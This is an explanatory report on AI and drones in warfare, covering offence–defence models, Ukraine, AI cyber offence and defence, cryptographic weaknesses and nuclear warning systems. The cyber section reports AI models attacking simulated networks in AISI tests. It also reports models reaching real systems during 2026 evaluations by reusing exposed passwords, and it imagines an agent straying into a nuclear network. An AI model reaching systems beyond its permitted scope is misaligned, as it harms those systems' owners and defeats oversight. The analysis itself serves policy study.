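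Those prices may rise. Norman Augustine, an American defence executive, showed how steeply the price of fighter aircraft rises over time. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* revisits his study and finds that autonomous aircraft could be a more affordable alternative, but warns that the cost of these programmes may grow too. If a robot cost more than a third as much as the fighter it has to beat, it would no longer be the better buy under the square law. RAND advises the Pentagon not to load every robot with expensive features.

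Purchase prices also leave out upkeep, which the US government estimated at $1.58 trillion over the life of the F-35 fighter programme. Robots might save even more on upkeep than on purchase. They need no pilot training, and RAND expects that air forces could store them for years like missiles and test them only occasionally.

Sophisticated weapons may also be valuable as a deterrent, apart from their use in battle. A statistical analysis in War on the Rocks measured the sophistication, rather than the number, of countries' aircraft, submarines, satellites and similar systems. It found that the United States had kept a large lead since at least the late 1980s, that few countries had managed to imitate it, and that the lead had probably deterred some countries. It is hard to know whether a stockpile of cheap drones would deter opponents equally well, partly because they may find it harder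 to judge.

### Who commands a robotic force

RAND thinks that armies with many robots will keep mission command, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. It does not expect AI to push armies to the extremes of a single system that controls every unit or swarms that make all their own decisions.

RAND's reason is that commanders lack information more than brainpower. A forward unit may know that a bridge is down, while headquarters may know that enemy reinforcements are on the way. Better software at both levels doesn't give either what the other knows, especially if the enemy is jamming their radios. RAND is less worried on this point than Payne, who expected battlefield machines to outpace their commanders.

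### What happens when both sides build more

Lanchester's laws treat the two sides alike, so they can't show whether a general increase in numbers helps the attacker or the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, take up this question. They start with a function, F(A, D), that gives the expected success of an attack when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. One of their measures of the offence–defence balance is:

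ratio for success = D ÷ (smallest A that gives the attacker a chosen level of success)

The balance can be measured as the ratio of the defender's investment to the investment an attacker needs to just beat it, so a higher ratio means that attack is easier. Some earlier definitions treated the ratio as fixed, so that if $3 million of attacking forces could just beat $1 million of defences, $6 million could just beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe allow the ratio to change as the defender's investment grows. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks, it first rises and then falls, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

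Suppose there are 100 approaches to a defended area, and the attacker and defender each have enough drones to cover some of them but don't know which ones the other has covered. The attacker gets through wherever it has a drone and the defender has none. If each side covers a share p of the approaches, the attacker gets through on 100 × p × (1 − p) of them on average.

| Share of approaches that each side covers | Approaches where the attacker gets through |
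|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

In this model, adding drones to both sides at first mainly helps the attacker find gaps in the defence. As the numbers keep growing, the defender has enough drones to saturate the area and close the gaps. A real attacker would scout for gaps first and could send ten drones down an approach that one drone guards, so the defender would need many more drones than the model implies.

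Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France's defences failed in 1940 partly because France had not spent enough to cover its whole border. It did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortifications, along the Belgian frontier, and cost was apparently a significant factor. If France and Germany had both spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap and done notably better.

A shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), applies the idea to drone swarms, which it suggests could eventually contain billions of drones. As swarms grew, they would first help attackers concentrate on weakly defended targets, or on the weak side of a single target such as an aircraft carrier, but defensive swarms might later gain the advantage.

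Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence follows the same pattern. One possible reason is that the defender never reaches full coverage, however many interceptors it adds to match the attacker's missiles. If each missile needs its own interceptor and each interceptor works 90 per cent of the time, then on average one missile in an attack of 10 gets through, and 100 in an attack of 1,000.

The theory doesn't include an estimate of how many drones it takes to reach the turning point, so we can't tell from the theory alone whether today's armies have passed it.

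### Arguments for the attacker and the defender

Kallenborn points out in *Swords and Shields* that most autonomous weapons so far have served tactical defence. Land and sea mines are the simplest kind, and many warships carry automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. But these weapons can also support an aggressive war, for example by protecting an invading army's vehicles.

Attackers gain from autonomy mainly because they choose the time and place of an attack. They can mass cheap drones against one part of an air defence network and exhaust it before their crewed aircraft arrive. Autonomous trucks could also help supply an advance, although Kallenborn notes that an uncrewed convoy may respond badly to an ambush.

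Attacking with robots also puts fewer of a country's own soldiers at risk, which may make governments more willing to start wars. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), which investigates this worry, notes that existing research suggests uncrewed weapons might affect leaders' readiness to use lethal force, but that the impact is still unclear.

The defender's weapons can be cheaper because they don't have to travel. A mine, for example, needs no engine. The defender also knows the ground, while attacking robots have to cope with unfamiliar terrain that the defender may have prepared to confuse them. In Syria, Russia's Uran-9, an uncrewed combat vehicle, had trouble detecting enemies more than 2 kilometres away, and its sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving. Ground robots have improved since then, as Ukraine's attack at Lyptsi in 2024 showed.

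Attackers also have to leave cover, which can put them at a large disadvantage. In a 1962 variant of Lanchester's model, hidden defenders use aimed fire against attackers in the open, while the attackers can only fire into the area where they think the defenders are. In this model, 10 defenders beat 100 attackers and lose only five of their own if each defender destroys attackers 1,000 times as fast as one attacker's blind fire destroys any particular defender.

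If the attackers could aim and started with the same hit rate, the two sides would wipe each other out. The defenders do better when hidden because blind fire hits fewer of them as their numbers fall. In this model, surveillance drones can help either side. They expose attackers crossing open ground, but if they also find the defenders, the defenders lose their main advantage.

### The front line in Ukraine

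Ukraine is the largest test of these arguments so far. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones accounted for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes, as Thomas reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026). ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) puts Russian casualties from Ukrainian drones at 302,000 between January and late October, or about 1,000 a day.

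Both figures come from the Ukrainian side, which has an interest in showing that its drones work. A share of strikes can also differ from a share of losses, since several drones may hit one vehicle and one shell may wound several people. But even if the true figures are much lower, drones have become the main weapon at the front.

Drones have also made a wide strip of land deadly. Myre (2026), in *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone*, describes a band about 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometres) wide on both sides of the front line, where the vast majority of casualties occur. The front is more than 700 miles long and has barely moved in four years. CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones* reports an estimate by Russian military bloggers that soldiers who reach certain parts of the front survive for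 an average of 20 to 35 minutes. The estimate is rough and covers only some of the worst places, but it is consistent with attackers being caught in the open.

Drones have also let a smaller army hold its ground. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia and increasingly uses machines to defend its front line, according to Livingstone's *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026). This supports the claim that autonomy can make defence easier, at least for a country short of people.

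However, drones can't be the only cause of the stalemate. The front had largely stopped moving by the end of 2022, when artillery still did most of the killing, and mines and trenches would slow an attack even without drones overhead. RAND's study of the war's lessons also gives several reasons why attackers face greater difficulty when they cannot win control of the air: persistent surveillance, better ways to disrupt command, and the combination of surveillance with long-range weapons. It adds that the offence–defence balance can change quickly.

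Drones endanger defenders too. The dangerous band extends behind both armies, so troops who are safe enough in a bunker may be in great danger when they leave it or receive food and ammunition. An attacker that could cut off supplies for long enough might take the position without storming it.

### Guidance after the link fails

Much of this is remote control rather than AI. Most drones in Ukraine had human pilots when *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre, 2024) described a visit to the country's drone makers and pilots. A remotely piloted drone is useless without its radio link, so both sides jam each other's links.

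Autonomous terminal guidance is one way to counter jamming. The pilot flies the drone close to the target and marks the target on the screen. Software on board then tracks it across video frames and steers towards it, so the drone no longer needs its radio link to the pilot. The target may still escape behind trees or smoke. Pilots can also control a drone through a long optical fibre, which is almost impossible to jam and needs no AI.

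Jamming has pushed armies towards this kind of software, but the Ukrainian figures count all drones together, so they don't show how many hits relied on software and how many on a pilot. The evidence that drones have strengthened the defence in Ukraine is therefore much better than the evidence that AI has done so.

Terminal guidance could help both attackers and defenders. It probably does the most harm to vehicles crossing open ground, because a jammer is one of the few protections they can carry. But it would also let an attacker's drones hit a trench full of jammers.

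A piloted drone occupies one person for its entire flight, so the number of pilots limits how many drones an army can fly at once. If more complete autonomy let one person launch 50 drones and leave them to find their own targets, the army could use its numbers in the way the square law assumes. In September 2026 Fedorov called for an "Army of Robots", so Ukraine may well move towards this kind of autonomy.

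### Long-range strikes and the price of interceptors

Drones give the attacker more of an advantage far behind the front than along it. A band 16 kilometres deep along the whole front line covers about 18,000 square kilometres, or 3 per cent of Ukraine. Two large armies can fill that strip with drones, but neither can fill a whole country, so an attacker who sends drones against refineries or power stations can usually find a gap in the defences. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the front may be past the turning point while the contest over distant targets has yet to reach it.

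Such strikes do a lot of damage but don't capture territory. A country can be easy to bombard and still be very hard to invade, so it makes little sense to speak of a single offence–defence balance for drones.

The air war over Iran added to worries about the cost of defence. A Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million, according to EurAsian Times, yet air-defence crews often use it against mass-produced Shahed drones. Most estimates of a Shahed's price are in the tens of thousands of dollars. At $40,000 each, 100 Shaheds would cost as much as one interceptor.

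That comparison leaves out the value of what the drones would have hit. During the war, Iranian missiles destroyed an American E-3 Sentry, a radar aircraft worth about $300 million, at a base in the Gulf. An interceptor that costs $4 million is worth firing if it reduces the chance of losing such an aircraft by more than 1.3 percentage points. The price understates the loss, since the United States now has only 15 E-3s and a replacement is years away.

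A bigger problem is that the defender can run out of interceptors. Suppose a base has 50 interceptors and the attacker sends 60 drones, followed by five ballistic missiles, which are harder to stop and do more damage. If the crews fire an interceptor at each drone until they run out, they will have none left for the missiles. They could let some drones through, but they would have to decide within minutes which ones were harmless.

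Cheaper interceptors would ease this problem. Ukraine now uses small drones to chase and ram Shaheds. If such a drone costs $5,000 and half of them hit, the defender spends about $10,000 to destroy a $40,000 Shahed. However, cheap interceptors have a short range, so the defender must spread large numbers of them around the country and again faces the saturation problem.

Iran's cheap weapons also did not stop the American air campaign. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) recounts that AI tools helped to plan it, but many of the aircraft were expensive and crewed. The United States and Israel could operate freely over much of Iran, while neither Russia nor Ukraine can do so over the other's army. Control of the air may explain more of the difference between the two wars than drones do.

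### Attack and defence at sea

Warships are large and expensive, and they have little cover on the open sea. Many drones can therefore attack one ship at once from several directions, much as in the square law. Ukraine, which had lost most of its navy, used explosive drone boats and missiles to push Russian warships out of the western Black Sea.

Ukraine was attacking ships to defend its coast, and geography helped. Small drones have limited range, so they are most dangerous near the shore they are launched from. An invasion fleet has to come close to that shore, where it would also meet sea mines. Far fewer of these weapons could reach it in the middle of an ocean. Cheap naval drones therefore seem more likely to hinder landings than to help them, though a blockading navy could use the same weapons against merchant ships.

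### Is this a revolution in military affairs?

Analysts have argued for decades over which technologies cause a revolution in military affairs, meaning a fundamental change in how wars are fought. The phrase was popular in the 1990s, when some officials hoped that new sensors and precision weapons would "lift the fog of war", according to CSET. CSET still finds the idea useful for thinking about AI. As usually defined, such a revolution requires new technology, weapons that use it, new ways of fighting, and organisations that change to suit them.

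Some people expect AI to bring a change on that scale. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described explosive-carrying drones the size of a jar that could kill every man of fighting age in a city while leaving its buildings intact. An article in War on the Rocks names several military writers who also think lethal drone swarms may be imminent, but argues that past military revolutions were often less radical than their advocates assumed.

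Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, makes the more specific objection that the results of military automation depend on the institutions around it. A drone that works well in one army may achieve little in another that takes a year to approve a software change. Lindsay also asked ChatGPT about the military implications of AI and got a confident list of uses, from autonomous weapons to logistics. Lindsay treats the list as a reflection of the large speculative literature on the subject.

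The war in Ukraine gives the sceptics some support. The ground there is mostly open, neither side controls the air, and both armies had dug in before drones became the main weapon. Drones might do less in a dense forest or a large city, where they lose sight of people more easily. But it's hard to explain how a band tens of kilometres wide along the front became so dangerous within a few years unless drones played a large role.

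The two camps are closer on organisation than they seem. ScienceBlog reports that RAND considers the use of AI in war as much an organisational challenge as a technological one. RAND expects armed forces that simply add AI to their existing methods to lose to those that rethink those methods. If that is right, a rival's stock of drones is a poor guide to how well it could attack. Governments can count drones, but they may not find out how well an army has learned to use them until a war begins.

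## AI in cyber attack and cyber defence

Cyber weapons are even harder to count than drones, because a government can photograph a rival's drone factory but usually can't tell which of its own networks the rival already knows how to enter. AI could change cyber warfare faster than any other part of warfare, because almost everything in it is software, which AI models can now read, test and write.

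### Finding flaws and fixing them

Many intrusions begin with a vulnerability, a flaw in a program or its settings that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. AI helps both attackers and defenders find these flaws faster, but an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find many, write a correction (a patch) for each, and install it on every affected machine.

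Suppose a network has n usable flaws, and an attacker has a chance q of finding each one. Then:

chance of finding a way in = 1 − (1 − q)^n

| Flaws left in the network | Attacker finds each with 2% chance | Attacker finds each with 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 99% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 2 | 4% | 19% |

A defender who fixes 40 of 50 flaws cuts the risk from 64 to 18 per cent. If AI then makes the attacker five times better at finding flaws, the risk rises to 65 per cent, and the defender has to fix eight of the remaining ten to undo that increase.

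Defenders can also use several layers of protection. If an intruder has to pass three independent barriers, with a 10 per cent chance of passing each, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds on average. An attacker whose software makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A fourth barrier of the same quality lowers that to about 10 per cent. A lot therefore depends on whether AI reduces the cost of another attempt more than the cost of another barrier.

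### Eighteen arguments about who has the advantage

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to work out how AI affects that balance. Andrew Lohn, who also co-wrote the 2018 RAND study of AI and nuclear war, searched the literature for claims that attackers or defenders have a built-in advantage, and found nine for each side. Lohn then considered how AI at several levels of ability would affect each claimed advantage, without trying to decide which claims were right or add them up. The table covers five of the claimed advantages for defenders.

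| Defenders' advantage | How AI could strengthen it | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| They design the network | Small organisations get expert help with their settings | An attacker tricks the defending software into making harmful changes |
| They can limit the damage | AI identifies risks that people overlook | Automation removes manual controls, and staff lose the skill to use them |
| They can watch everything on the network | AI reads far more records than people can, at any hour | Attackers disguise their activity with patterns that fool the AI |
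| They can install powerful computers | They run larger models than an intruder can use unnoticed | The advantage disappears when attackers can work elsewhere, for example on public code |
| Attackers must get past every barrier | AI detects and expels intruders sooner | AI speeds up intruders more, or multiplies their attempts |

The other four of defenders' nine advantages are that they outnumber attackers and can share what they learn, that attacks take time, that attacking risks escalation, and that attackers are acting illegitimately. AI clearly threatens the advantage defenders get from the time attacks take.

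Attackers are said to need only one success, to choose the target, time and goal, and to find targets easily. Defenders, meanwhile, need reliable systems, have more bureaucracy, and suffer from both systematic and systemic weaknesses. AI probably strengthens the claim that attackers need only one success, by reducing the effort each attempt takes. It could either reduce or worsen shared weaknesses, since it can help organisations find a flaw they have in common, but organisations that all rely on the same AI model also share its blind spots.

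Lohn notes a common belief that the best attackers can breach any target given enough time. If so, expert AI attackers would often beat expert AI defenders. But the belief holds only if there are always more flaws to find. Defenders with AI might find and fix most flaws first, or write more programs whose security they can prove mathematically.

In its summary of the work, CSET concludes that AI has no single effect on the balance between cyber attack and defence. Defenders could gain more than attackers if AI does their routine work reliably, if they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws, and if they use their power to slow intruders. CSET considers this outcome far from guaranteed.

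### Why attackers may benefit first

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more worried. Its *Tipping the Scales* (2025) accepts that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, but gives three reasons why this could change.

One reason is that attackers can tolerate failure better than defenders. If an AI system makes the wrong decision in 1 per cent of cases, an attacker can try again. A defender whose system handles 10,000 suspicious events a day would get 100 of them wrong, and some of those mistakes might disconnect a hospital or a radar station. The defender therefore has to keep people involved or limit what the software may do, and both slow its response.

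Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has similarly warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-enabled attacks will probably outpace automated defences (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

CNAS also worries that the most capable models need so much computing power to run that a defender may be unable to afford them for every system, while an attacker can concentrate on a few systems.

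The third reason is speed. Cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, though many experts had expected them to be decisive. CNAS explains that a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which makes it hard to coordinate with an army's movements. AI that could carry out a whole attack by itself would remove much of this difficulty.

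### Why defenders may benefit later

The 2026 RAND report by Burdette and colleagues argues that AI will in time write code with fewer flaws, which favours defenders. The benefit also depends on how much code AI produces. If AI halved the number of flaws per line but tripled the number of lines, the total number of flaws would rise by half.

Old software is the problem in the meantime, and military equipment can stay in service for decades. A simple formula shows why slow repairs matter:

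known flaws still open = flaws found per month × average months to fix one

Suppose attackers find ten flaws a month in a cloud service and ten a month in an army's radios. The cloud service's owner fixes each flaw within three days, so about one is open at any time. The army updates its radios once a year, so a flaw stays open for six months on average and about 60 are open at any time. If AI made the search ten times faster, about 10 flaws would be open in the cloud service and about 600 in the radios, until the flaws began to run out. The army can't install patches as they arrive because it has to check that each one doesn't stop the radios working in combat.

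The same AI could help attackers for some years and defenders afterwards, much as Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling argument implies. Civilian companies could start to see the defensive benefit long before armed forces do.

There are signs that the repair work has sped up. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said the Linux project had patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in its kernel, the core of the operating system, in a single month. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also tested them for defence. In two weeks, its staff used several models to find real faults in a staging version of its own research platform, including one that let malicious users impersonate others.

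### What AI models could do in 2026

AISI tests how well models can carry out cyber attacks by using cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

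AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier company network, this range had no deliberately weak route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
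|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took the five hours in the title and cost about $50. At these prices, CNAS's worry about cost looks less serious for small networks, since a defender could run such a test every week for under $9,000 a year. A large organisation would need many more tests and would still have to fix the flaws found.

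Several test conditions made the attack easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that automated security controls were running, but nobody was watching the network or responding. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although the models had no passwords. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public versions will do. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in.

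A security team might well have noticed an intruder during the 15 hours of a typical run. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can move through a network once inside than that they can break in and stay hidden. AISI plans to test these two abilities separately. It describes its findings as a lower bound on the models' ability. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 22 per cent.

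Tests on real products show similar progress but lower success rates. The security firm Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 63 per cent of the firm's easy challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On hard challenges, the rate rose from 17 to 39 per cent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

Evidence from actual attacks is more mixed. In August, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). In early November the NCSC had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws companies were discovering. Three weeks later it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers were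 using cheap models and known weaknesses, so for now AI seems to be helping them breach organisations that neglect basic security more than it helps them defeat good defences.

### Weaknesses in encryption

AI has also found weaknesses in the mathematics used to secure communications. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

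More serious findings followed. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, newer cryptographic methods that the US government chose to resist future quantum computers. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

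They did not name the affected methods. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. These are the two main families of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met agree on a secret key or check a digital signature.

Armed forces depend on public-key cryptography too, though they can protect some links with secret keys that they deliver by hand. The most obvious danger is to old messages. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later. A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca describes when this matters. Data is at risk if:

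years it must stay secret + years needed to replace the encryption > years until someone can break it

A submarine's position is out of date within days, but a war plan or warhead design may have to stay secret for decades. The US government has moved its deadline for replacing its encryption from 2035 to 2030. If it sends a war plan using the old encryption in 2030 and the plan must stay secret for 20 years, that encryption has to remain unbroken until 2050.

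Forged digital signatures could do more immediate harm. Many machines use these signatures to check that a software update comes from the real manufacturer, so an attacker who could forge one might install hostile software on them. The signature method is hard to replace on old equipment, and the NSA's advice includes identifying equipment that cannot be patched, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

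Otto also reports that separate Anthropic research weakened the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, but did not break them in practice. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Anthropic and OpenAI say this research is unrelated to the weaknesses they reported to the government. The research still suggests that armed forces should buy equipment whose encryption they can replace more than once.

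The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued in July that AI was becoming good at codebreaking just as the world was choosing new cryptographic methods, so researchers could find weak ones before everyone depended on them. This is less reassuring for a nuclear-armed rival of the United States, because American officials learned of the weaknesses first and the rival can't know whether those officials are already reading its messages.

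### Isolated networks, old hardware and suppliers

The most sensitive military networks are not connected to the internet. Lohn cites the nuclear arsenal as a system that defenders keep offline because no convenience would justify the risk. Isolation should also hinder AI attackers, because a program inside such a network can't query a large model in a distant data centre. It is limited to whatever it carries with it or can run on the victim's computers.

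But isolation can fail. The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though the plant's control network was not connected to the internet. Someone who carries in an infected device gives the attacker initial access to the network, which is roughly where the models in the Zero Energy test started. The success at Cooling Tower suggests that AI models can now attack specialised industrial equipment too, at least in simulation.

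Old hardware offers some protection because few people understand it. Until 2019, an American nuclear messaging system used 8-inch floppy disks. AI may erode this protection, since a model can learn an obsolete programming language from its manuals and review old code at length. The same ability could help the owner find flaws before an enemy does. However, if the manufacturer no longer exists or the hardware accepts no updates, the owner may only be able to isolate the machine further or replace it.

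New equipment brings in more suppliers. Suppose a command system contains 300 components from outside companies, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of carrying hidden malicious code. The chance that at least one does is 26 per cent. If AI inspection caught nine out of ten bad components, the chance would fall to about 3 per cent. Defenders can inspect components before installing them, so they should be able to use AI here without risking a breakdown in a working system.

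### When spying looks like preparation for attack

A state may enter a rival's command network only to learn what the rival's forces are doing. But an intruder who can read messages can often also delete them or shut the network down, so an owner who discovers the intrusion has to guess its purpose.

Lohn's study also covers 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis collected. They include the claims that attack is a "lesser included case" of espionage, that states find it hard to signal their intentions in cyberspace, and that cyber weapons are likely to be used first in a war. A secret way into a network loses its value when the owner finds and closes it, so an attacker has a reason to use it early.

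Bayes' rule applies here, as it does when a seeker judges a possible decoy. Suppose a government in a crisis thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance its rival is about to attack. It then finds hostile software in its missile-warning network. If the rival would plant such software 90 per cent of the time before an attack and 30 per cent of the time for ordinary spying, the chance of an attack rises to about 1 in 7. Spying is still the more likely explanation, but few leaders would ignore a 1 in 7 chance of nuclear attack. They might disperse their missiles, and the rival could see this as preparation for war.

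AI could make such discoveries more common by making intrusions easier and reducing the effort they take. It could also cause intrusions that no official intended. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. If an intelligence agency told an AI agent to collect information on a rival's air force, the agent might follow a shared connection into a nuclear network. The agency could limit where the agent may go, but it would have to set those limits without knowing exactly how the rival's networks connect.

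CNAS warns that attacks at machine speed would also make it harder for people to de-escalate. An agent could enter a warning network and set off an alarm within minutes, while the government that sent it might need hours to work out what had happened and persuade the other side that it was a mistake.

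## Where AI enters nuclear warning and command

A false alarm in a missile-warning network, whatever its cause, starts the same procedure as a real attack. That procedure can end with a national leader deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. The American procedure is the best documented. Hays (2026) describes it step by step in *On the Precipice*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank.

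The American nuclear command system has to meet two demands that often conflict. It must always carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons, even during an attack, and it must never let anyone use them without one. Faster software mostly helps with the first demand, while many of the safeguards that meet the second work by slowing people down.

### From the first sensor reading to the launch crews

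Infrared satellites would probably detect an attack first, from the heat of the missiles' exhaust. Ground radars pick up the missiles later, when they rise above the horizon. Software has done part of this work since the 1950s, when radar computers filtered out clutter. Machine learning might separate missiles from other objects more reliably. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the US company Northrop Grumman was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Such software might misclassify a weapon that is missing from its training data, such as a glide vehicle that changes course in flight.

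The United States is also adding many small satellites to the few large ones it now relies on for warning. The large ones are formally certified for nuclear use. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to data from uncertified satellites, and how anyone could certify an AI program that combines data from both kinds.

Analysts at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together, then assess whether a launch is an attack. US guidance calls for two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. AI could combine the sources faster than people can. Mishra and Reiner report that a NORAD program called Pathfinder already merges data from more than 300 sensors that used to be kept in separate systems. But if a single program combines the sources, its mistake may look like agreement between several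 sensors.

If the warning holds up, officials use a series of conference calls to review the data, then a missile attack conference to coordinate the response, and a final call to oversee the sending of orders. The president chooses from prepared options or new ones that planners have adapted to the crisis. AI could simulate how the enemy might react to each option, and researchers have already tested what language models advise in such situations. Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit decision to use AI at these critical points. If it did use AI there, the software might leave out a good option or present a guess about the enemy as a firm prediction, and a president with a few minutes to decide could hardly check.

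To give an order, the president proves his identity with codes from a card that he keeps on or near him. Military staff turn the order into a short encrypted message and send it by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines. AI could detect jamming and reroute messages around it. But software that can reroute orders is also a target, since an intruder who controlled it might block a genuine order.

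The launch crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act separately. Most US nuclear weapons also have an electronic lock that opens only with a code. Hays notes that designers deliberately made the locks slow to leave time for a last human check, so there is little reason to speed up this step. AI might still help by monitoring for faults or attempted tampering, although corrupted monitoring software could itself weaken the lock.

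Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an attack from another continent, and at only minutes for some missiles fired from submarines. If assessing the warning takes 5 minutes, and sending the order and launching takes another 5, the president has 20 minutes to decide with a 30-minute warning and 5 minutes with a 15-minute warning. If AI cut the assessment to 2 minutes, the president would have 8 minutes with a 15-minute warning.

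This deadline matters only for launch on warning, since submarines at sea could retaliate much later. The United States deliberately leaves it unclear whether it would launch on warning.

### How likely an alarm is to be right

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even an excellent detector would produce mostly false alarms, for the same reason as in the search for missile launchers. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system assesses ten suspicious events a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being a nuclear attack. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000. There would then be an attack about once every 270 years and a false alarm about once every 27, so only about 9 per cent of alarms would be real attacks.

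If a second sensor of the same quality makes mistakes unrelated to the first one's, and both report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to 99.99 per cent. Two such sensors would both raise a false alarm over the same event only about once in 2.7 million years.

However, a single AI system that interprets both the infrared and the radar data could undo most of this gain, because a flaw in the software can cause a false alarm in both.

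| How often the second source repeats a false alarm from the first | Chance that the attack is real when both report one |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 100,000 (independent errors) | 99.99% |
| 1 time in 100 | 91% |
| 1 time in 10 | 49% |
| Half the time | 16% |
| Every time | 9% |

Engineers could avoid most of this problem by using separate software for each sensor, trained on separate data, and letting a person compare the results. That would give up part of the benefit of fusion, which is to find faint signals that no single sensor shows clearly.

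Interpreting an alarm also requires knowledge from outside the sensors. In a severe crisis, the chance that a suspicious event is an attack might be one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, and an alarm from a single sensor would then be right about 99 per cent of the time. Agahi points out that AI systems may lack the understanding of politics and military affairs needed to estimate how likely an attack was before the alarm. People can also misjudge this, and leaders who mistakenly think war is close will be too ready to believe a false alarm.

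### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had loaded a training tape simulating such an attack into a computer in live use. Missile crews went on higher alert and fighter aircraft took off. Officers then contacted the warning sites directly and learned that neither the satellites nor the radars had detected any missiles. The alert ended within minutes, and officials never called a missile attack conference.

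In June 1980 a faulty computer chip put false numbers of incoming missiles on screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters that controlled American bombers. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed in no sensible pattern, the screens at different command posts did not match, and the sensors had again detected nothing.

On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused a new Soviet satellite system to report the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radars later detected no missiles.

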